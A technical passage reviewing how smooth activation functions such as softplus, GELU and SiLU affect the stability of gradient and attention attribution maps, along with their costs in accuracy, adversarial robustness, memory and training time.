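Some attribution methods for transformers use the attention weights instead of the input gradient. These weights determine how much each token draws on the others. A high learning rate often made the resulting attribution maps less stable. For attention rollout, which combines the weights across layers, sensitivity rose from 0.12 to 0.35. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this to softmax, which forces the weights to add up to 1. A higher learning rate concentrates the weights on fewer patches, so an attack can shift the weights further.

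To test this, they replaced softmax(QKᵀ) with kernelised attention, φ(Q)φ(K)ᵀ, whose weights need not add up to 1. Q and K hold the queries and keys, and φ is a function applied to each entry. With GELU as φ, a high learning rate lowered the sensitivity of rollout from 0.29 to 0.17 and that of the last layer's attention map from 0.47 to 0.33. Maps that combine attention with gradients became less stable, with sensitivity rising from 0.73 to 1.01.

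Mehrpanah and colleagues also tried ReLU, softplus, a shifted ELU and cosine similarity, but only GELU gave the improvement. Softplus is smooth too, so smoothness alone cannot explain the result, and they do not explain why the two differ. These results are for attention maps and do not show that GELU is better than softplus for input gradients.

### Gradients that the predictions do not determine

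All these methods aim to keep the gradient from changing much between nearby inputs. But two networks can make the same predictions on all realistic images and still have different gradients. Realistic images occupy only a small part of input space, and the data provide little information about how the output should change in directions that lead away from it. The gradient in those directions is therefore partly arbitrary. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) argue in *Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that robust training reduces the arbitrary part by making the network less sensitive to changes in those directions.

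Suppose that two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in the data. The three linear models below then give the same output for every image:

| Model | Gradient | Largest output change if each pixel moves by ε | Squared length of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ + x₂ | (3, 1) | 4ε | 10 |
| 2x₁ + 2x₂ | (2, 2) | 4ε | 8 |
| 10x₁ − 6x₂ | (10, −6) | 16ε | 136 |

Adversarial training would rule out the third model, because small changes that make the pixels differ have a large effect on its output, but it would not distinguish between the first two. A penalty on the squared length of the gradient would select the second. Robust training can therefore narrow the range of possible gradients, but it does not always narrow it to one.

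A smooth activation does not settle which of the three models to prefer. All three have a Hessian of zero, so their maps are perfectly stable under changes to the input, and the curvature bound does not distinguish them. In the same way, two training runs of a softplus network could produce different gradients, each stable around every image but highlighting different pixels.

Robust training also leaves the gradients of the class scores partly arbitrary. Adding the same function g(x) to every class score changes each score's gradient by ∇g but leaves the probabilities the same at every input. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so the change affects neither the ordinary nor the adversarial loss. Explaining the log-probability instead of the class score, as Mehrpanah and colleagues do, removes this ambiguity for any activation function.

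Smooth activations might still influence which gradients a network ends up with, since they change the course of training. The ten training runs per setting in the earlier study of grain could help test this. Correlating the maps of the same image across runs, separately for softplus and ReLU, would show whether the maps are more similar across softplus networks.

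## What smooth activations cost in accuracy and computation

How much accuracy a smooth activation loses and how much computation it adds depend on how far it departs from ReLU. GELU, SiLU and softplus with β of 10 or more stay close to ReLU, and developers already train large networks with GELU and SiLU. Softplus with β near 1, which made gradient maps much more stable in the convolutional experiments, departs further. At z = 0 it outputs about 0.69, while ReLU, GELU and SiLU output 0.

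### Accuracy at different values of β

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained convolutional networks on Imagenette with values of β from 0.8 to 10, for about 200 epochs, until the learning curves levelled off. Validation accuracy was lower with smoother activations. Their plot shows training and validation accuracy on a scale from about 70 to 90 per cent, so the strongest smoothing reduced validation accuracy by at most about 20 percentage points. They had expected a drop, because a smooth activation limits how well the network can learn sharp changes in its output.

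Other experiments found a much smaller loss of accuracy. In the small CIFAR-10 networks of Dombrowski and colleagues, accuracy stayed within about one point of the ReLU network's even at β = 0.5. In the 2026 comparison of training methods on Imagenette, a ResNet-50 reached 75 per cent accuracy with softplus at β = 1 and 77 per cent with ReLU and ordinary training.

In principle, lowering β doesn't reduce a network's capacity, because larger weights can undo the change. But training has to reach those weights from small starting values, and they make the gradient unstable again. If a task requires sharp changes in the output, the network can't have both the accuracy and a stable gradient.

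Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks*, prove that smooth activations can even be an advantage. They consider target functions of d inputs with s bounded derivatives. A network with N parameters and a smooth activation can approximate such a function with an error that shrinks as

N^(−s/d)

which is the best possible rate, and six or seven layers are enough for any s. With ReLU, the depth limits the rate, so smoother targets require deeper networks.

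The theorem covers softplus, GELU and SiLU, but it is of little use for image classifiers. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so with s = 2, halving the error would take 2^1,536 times as many parameters. The proof also allows the weights to grow faster than the fifth power of 1/error. Weights that large could make the gradient very unstable, even if the target function is smooth.

### Starting weights designed for ReLU

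Some of the accuracy loss may come from the choice of starting weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that ReLU networks have well-established initialisation schemes, while their softplus networks do not. The usual scheme for ReLU, He initialisation, draws each weight at random with variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. If the input to a ReLU follows a standard normal distribution, the mean square of its output is 1/2. Each weighted sum in the next layer then has variance n · (2/n) · 1/2 = 1, so the variance stays the same from layer to layer.

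The same calculation applies when another activation replaces ReLU. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the next layer's sums for two unrelated inputs, which is the square of the activation's mean output divided by the mean of its squared output.

| Activation | Variance of the next layer's sums | Correlation between unrelated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
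| GELU | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| SiLU | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 1.84 | 0.71 |
| Centred softplus, β = 1 | 0.57 | 0.04 |

With softplus at β = 1, the first layer already produces similar outputs for two unrelated images, because every unit adds a large positive offset whatever the image. The network first has to learn to separate them. The error signal also shrinks faster as it travels back through the network, since the mean square of the slope is 0.29, compared with 0.5 for ReLU. GELU, SiLU and softplus with β = 10 don't have this offset problem.

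Curvature cannot explain this difference. SiLU's second derivative at zero is only twice that of softplus with β = 1, yet it gives the lowest correlation of the uncentred functions. Centred softplus, which outputs 0 at z = 0, removes most of the offset. It suits a new network better than one already trained with ReLU.

Batch normalisation also removes the offset, since it subtracts the mean of each sum over a batch of images and rescales the result. This may be why the ResNet-50 lost only two points with softplus, while the plain convolutional networks could have lost more. To separate the effect of the offset from that of smoothness, one could retrain the plain networks with centred softplus and starting weights scaled to suit it. Any accuracy still missing at small β would then more likely come from the smoothness.

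### GELU and SiLU compared with ReLU

There is better evidence about mild smoothing. In *Gompertz Linear Units*, Das, Safari and colleagues (2025) trained nine image networks on ImageNet with several activations, using three random seeds for each. They were testing GoLU, their own smooth activation, so they had no obvious reason to favour either ReLU or GELU over the other. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

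| Network | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.7 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 75.2 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 75.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.0 | 74.6 | 72.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.5 | 76.9 | 76.8 |
| TinyViT | 82.9 | 83.1 | 82.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 72.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.1 | 79.4 | 79.2 |

GELU was more accurate than ReLU in six of the nine networks. The two always differed by less than one point, and GELU's average gain was 0.2 points. SiLU did worse, losing about two points of accuracy in DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/32. The ViT-B/32 result has a standard error of 2.15 points, so the three seeds must have differed widely, and the drop may not be typical. GELU's result on ViT-B/16 also has a large standard error, about one point.

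On CIFAR-10, GELU and ReLU differed in accuracy by less than half a point in all eight networks that Das and colleagues trained. In a small GPT-2 language model, GELU lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 17.8 to 17.5, while SiLU barely changed it.

ELU, which has no kink in its standard form, had the lowest accuracy in most of these experiments. It reached 71.9 per cent in ResNet-50 and 65.8 per cent in ViT-B/32. A smooth activation can therefore give poor accuracy, and each one needs its own test. The comparison did not include softplus, so it doesn't show how strong smoothing affects accuracy on ImageNet.

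It also used standard training recipes for each network. Developers designed the ResNet recipes for ReLU, which may have put GELU and SiLU at a slight disadvantage in those networks. Even so, replacing ReLU with GELU reduced accuracy little or not at all. The Imagenette transformer in the 2026 comparison looks like an exception, with 63 per cent accuracy using GELU and 67 per cent using ReLU. Its training set was more than a hundred times smaller than ImageNet's.

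### Smooth activations in adversarial training

Adversarial training gives developers a further reason to consider a smooth activation. The search for harmful perturbations follows the gradient, which at a kink poorly predicts the effect of a short step. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) tested whether this weakens the training. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with perturbations found in a single step, then attacked it with a 200-step search that could change each pixel value by up to 4 levels out of 255.

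In three of their networks, they kept ReLU in the forward pass and used the slope of softplus with β = 10 in the backward pass while searching for perturbations, updating the weights, or both. In two others, they replaced ReLU with a smooth activation in both passes.

| Activation during training | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| ReLU, softplus slope when searching for perturbations | 68.3% | 34.5% |
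| ReLU, softplus slope when updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| ReLU, softplus slope in both | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| Softplus, β = 10, throughout | almost unchanged | 38.7% |
| SiLU throughout | 69.7% | 42.3% |

The softplus slope helped more in the weight updates than in the search for perturbations, so the gain comes partly from better training in general and partly from harder examples. The softplus slope also raised accuracy slightly in ordinary training, from 76.8 to 77.0 per cent. Training the ReLU network for twice as long did not have the same effect, since it raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 1.8 points.

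Later results on CIFAR-10 were less favourable. *Smooth Adversarial Training* had used ImageNet. On CIFAR-10's smaller images, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found no clear advantage for smooth activations as a group. SiLU improved results by 0.8 points, or 1.1 points with additional unlabelled training images, but adding those images changed the ranking of the other activations. The paper concludes that ReLU remains a good choice.

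*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven activations in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, once with a fixed learning rate and once with a rate that falls during training. The table shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, for four of the activations.

| Activation | Fixed learning rate | Falling learning rate |
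|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 77.1% / 68.0% | 80.9% / 50.7% |
| Softplus | 79.4% / 49.7% | 74.9% / 58.9% |
| GELU | 80.3% / 38.3% | 81.9% / 37.5% |
| SiLU | 81.7% / 38.9% | 80.7% / 45.5% |

ReLU was far ahead in accuracy under attack when the learning rate was fixed. When the rate fell during training, softplus beat ReLU by eight points under attack but lost six points of clean accuracy. No other activation beat ReLU on both measures, and Dang and colleagues conclude that ReLU is usually the best choice.

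Their evidence is weaker than the size of these differences suggests. They tested accuracy with a single-step attack, which is much easier to withstand than a 200-step search. A single step also works less well against ReLU. When Xie and colleagues let a one-step attacker use the softplus slope in place of ReLU's, the accuracy of an adversarially trained ReLU network fell from 48.7 to 48.0 per cent. That effect is too small to explain a lead of 18 points or more. However, the results also vary greatly between similar settings. With a randomised version of ReLU, accuracy under attack fell from 55.7 to 39.3 per cent when the training attack went from 14 to 21 steps, although stronger training attacks should normally help. Ranking the activations would require repeated runs and a stronger test attack.

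Xie and colleagues' result is more reliable on the second point because they used a strong attack, but it doesn't show how much smoothing is best. SiLU, whose second derivative at zero is 0.5, did better than softplus, whose second derivative there was 2.5. Yu and colleagues found the best accuracy under attack at still higher values, between 4 and 10. The dataset or the activation's shape may matter as much as the activation's curvature.

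### Time per training step

ReLU needs one comparison per value. Softplus needs an exponential and a logarithm, and GELU needs the normal distribution function. Kang, Yang and Rocha Neto (2026), in *IGLU*, name the need for this function as a disadvantage of GELU, which software often replaces with a tanh-based approximation that takes less computation.

In most networks, however, the activation accounts for very little of the arithmetic. A convolutional unit with a 3 by 3 window and 256 input channels performs 2,304 multiplications before it applies the activation once. If the activation required as much computation as 20 multiplications, it would add less than 1 per cent. Reading and writing the values can take longer than the arithmetic, but ReLU requires the same reads and writes.

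The measured differences in training time are small. Das and colleagues timed GoLU, which is x · exp(−exp(−x)) and so needs two exponentials per value. Training took 1.00 to 1.05 times as long as with the baseline activation, except for DeepLabV3, a network that assigns a class to every pixel, which took 1.14 times as long. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) reports timings for networks that process graphs. ReLU had the shortest total training time for all three classifiers, at about 4,830 to 4,840 seconds, and GELU, SiLU and softplus took only slightly longer.

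Timings of very small networks can be misleading. *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026) reports that a training step on handwritten digits took 26.6 milliseconds with ReLU, 16.2 with GELU and 7.0 with GELU's approximation. The paper attributes these differences to the surrounding system and warns against using them to compare the speed of the activations.

A smooth activation does not even need an exponential. Kang and colleagues propose

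x/2 · (1 + σx/(1 + |σx|))

as a fast approximation to their own activation, where σ sets the sharpness. It uses only basic arithmetic, and they report that it matches the original's accuracy at a substantially lower computational cost. Its second derivative is σ/(1 + σ|x|)³, which never exceeds σ. With σ = 0.25, it therefore has the same largest curvature as softplus with β = 1. Its slope also stays between 0 and 1, and its output at zero is 0, so it avoids softplus's offset there. Kang and colleagues did not study attributions, but these properties make it a natural candidate for a test.

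### Memory and exact zeros

Training has to store values from the forward pass for use in the backward pass. To update a layer's weights, it needs the layer's inputs, which are the outputs y of the activations below. For ReLU, those outputs also reveal the slope, which is 1 wherever y is positive. The same is true of softplus, because

slope = 1 − exp(−βy)

so softplus needs no extra storage in principle. GELU and SiLU dip below zero and rise again, which means that two different values of z can give the same output. The software then has to keep z as well as y, or keep only z and compute y again during the backward pass.

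The first layer of ResNet-50 produces 64 maps of 112 by 112 values, or about 1.6 megabytes per image at 16 bits per value. Storing a second copy for a batch of 256 images would take about 410 megabytes. Recomputing y avoids that extra memory use but requires a little more arithmetic.

Computing an attribution takes less memory than training because the weights do not change. ReLU needs only one bit per unit to record whether the unit was on, or about 100 kilobytes for that layer. A smooth activation needs a number for each unit, which takes the full 1.6 megabytes. For a single image, neither amount is likely to matter on current hardware.

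Another advantage of ReLU is that it outputs exactly zero for every negative z. If half the units in a layer are off, half the multiplications in the next layer have a zero factor, and suitable hardware or software could skip them. Softplus with β = 1 still outputs 0.13 at z = −2, and SiLU outputs −0.24, so neither leaves many exact zeros to skip. Ordinary dense matrix multiplication performs every product whether or not a factor is zero, so it loses no speed from having fewer zeros. A device designed to skip zeros could lose up to half its speed in this example.

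### How many explanations repay the training cost

A smooth network takes slightly more computation to train but needs fewer passes for each explanation. The following calculation uses illustrative round numbers to show the scale.

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. Training for 90 epochs therefore takes about 115 million passes, each consisting of a forward and a backward pass for one image. An overhead of 5 per cent, at the upper end of what Das and colleagues usually measured, adds the equivalent of 5.76 million passes. If SmoothGrad would need 50 passes per explanation and the smooth network needs one, each explanation saves 49:

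5,760,000 / 49 ≈ 118,000 explanations

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Situation | Explanations needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 5% overhead, SmoothGrad with 50 samples | about 118,000 |
| 14% overhead, 50 samples | about 329,000 |
| 5% overhead, 10 samples | 640,000 |
| 5% overhead, 2,500 samples | about 2,300 |
| Retraining a finished ReLU network, 50 samples | about 2.5 million |

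In the last row, the developer already has a working ReLU network, so the added computation is the whole new training run, not just the overhead. Someone who wants to explain a deployed model is usually in this position, which makes retraining hard to justify by savings in computation alone. Retraining also produces a different network, which would need testing before it could replace the old one.

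Training passes take more computation than explanation passes because they also compute the derivatives for the weights. If they take 50% more, every figure in the table rises by 50%, and the first becomes about 176,000.

If the smooth activation also slows each prediction by 5 per cent, the extra time adds up for as long as the network is in use. A prediction needs only a forward pass, so an explanation that saves 49 forward and backward passes saves about as much time as 98 predictions take. That offsets the overhead on roughly 1,960 predictions. A service that explains fewer than one prediction in 1,960 would therefore lose more time to the activation than it saved on explanations.

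These savings are relative to SmoothGrad. Methods such as β-smoothing and SoftPullback smooth a trained ReLU network in about one pass, so a network trained with a smooth activation saves no computation over them and never offsets its extra training. If such a method took two passes, the smooth network would save one pass per explanation and would need 5.76 million explanations to offset the extra training. SmoothDiff reduces the savings in the same way. Where one of these methods is accurate enough, the remaining reason to train with a smooth activation is that the plain gradient is then the gradient of the network that makes the predictions.
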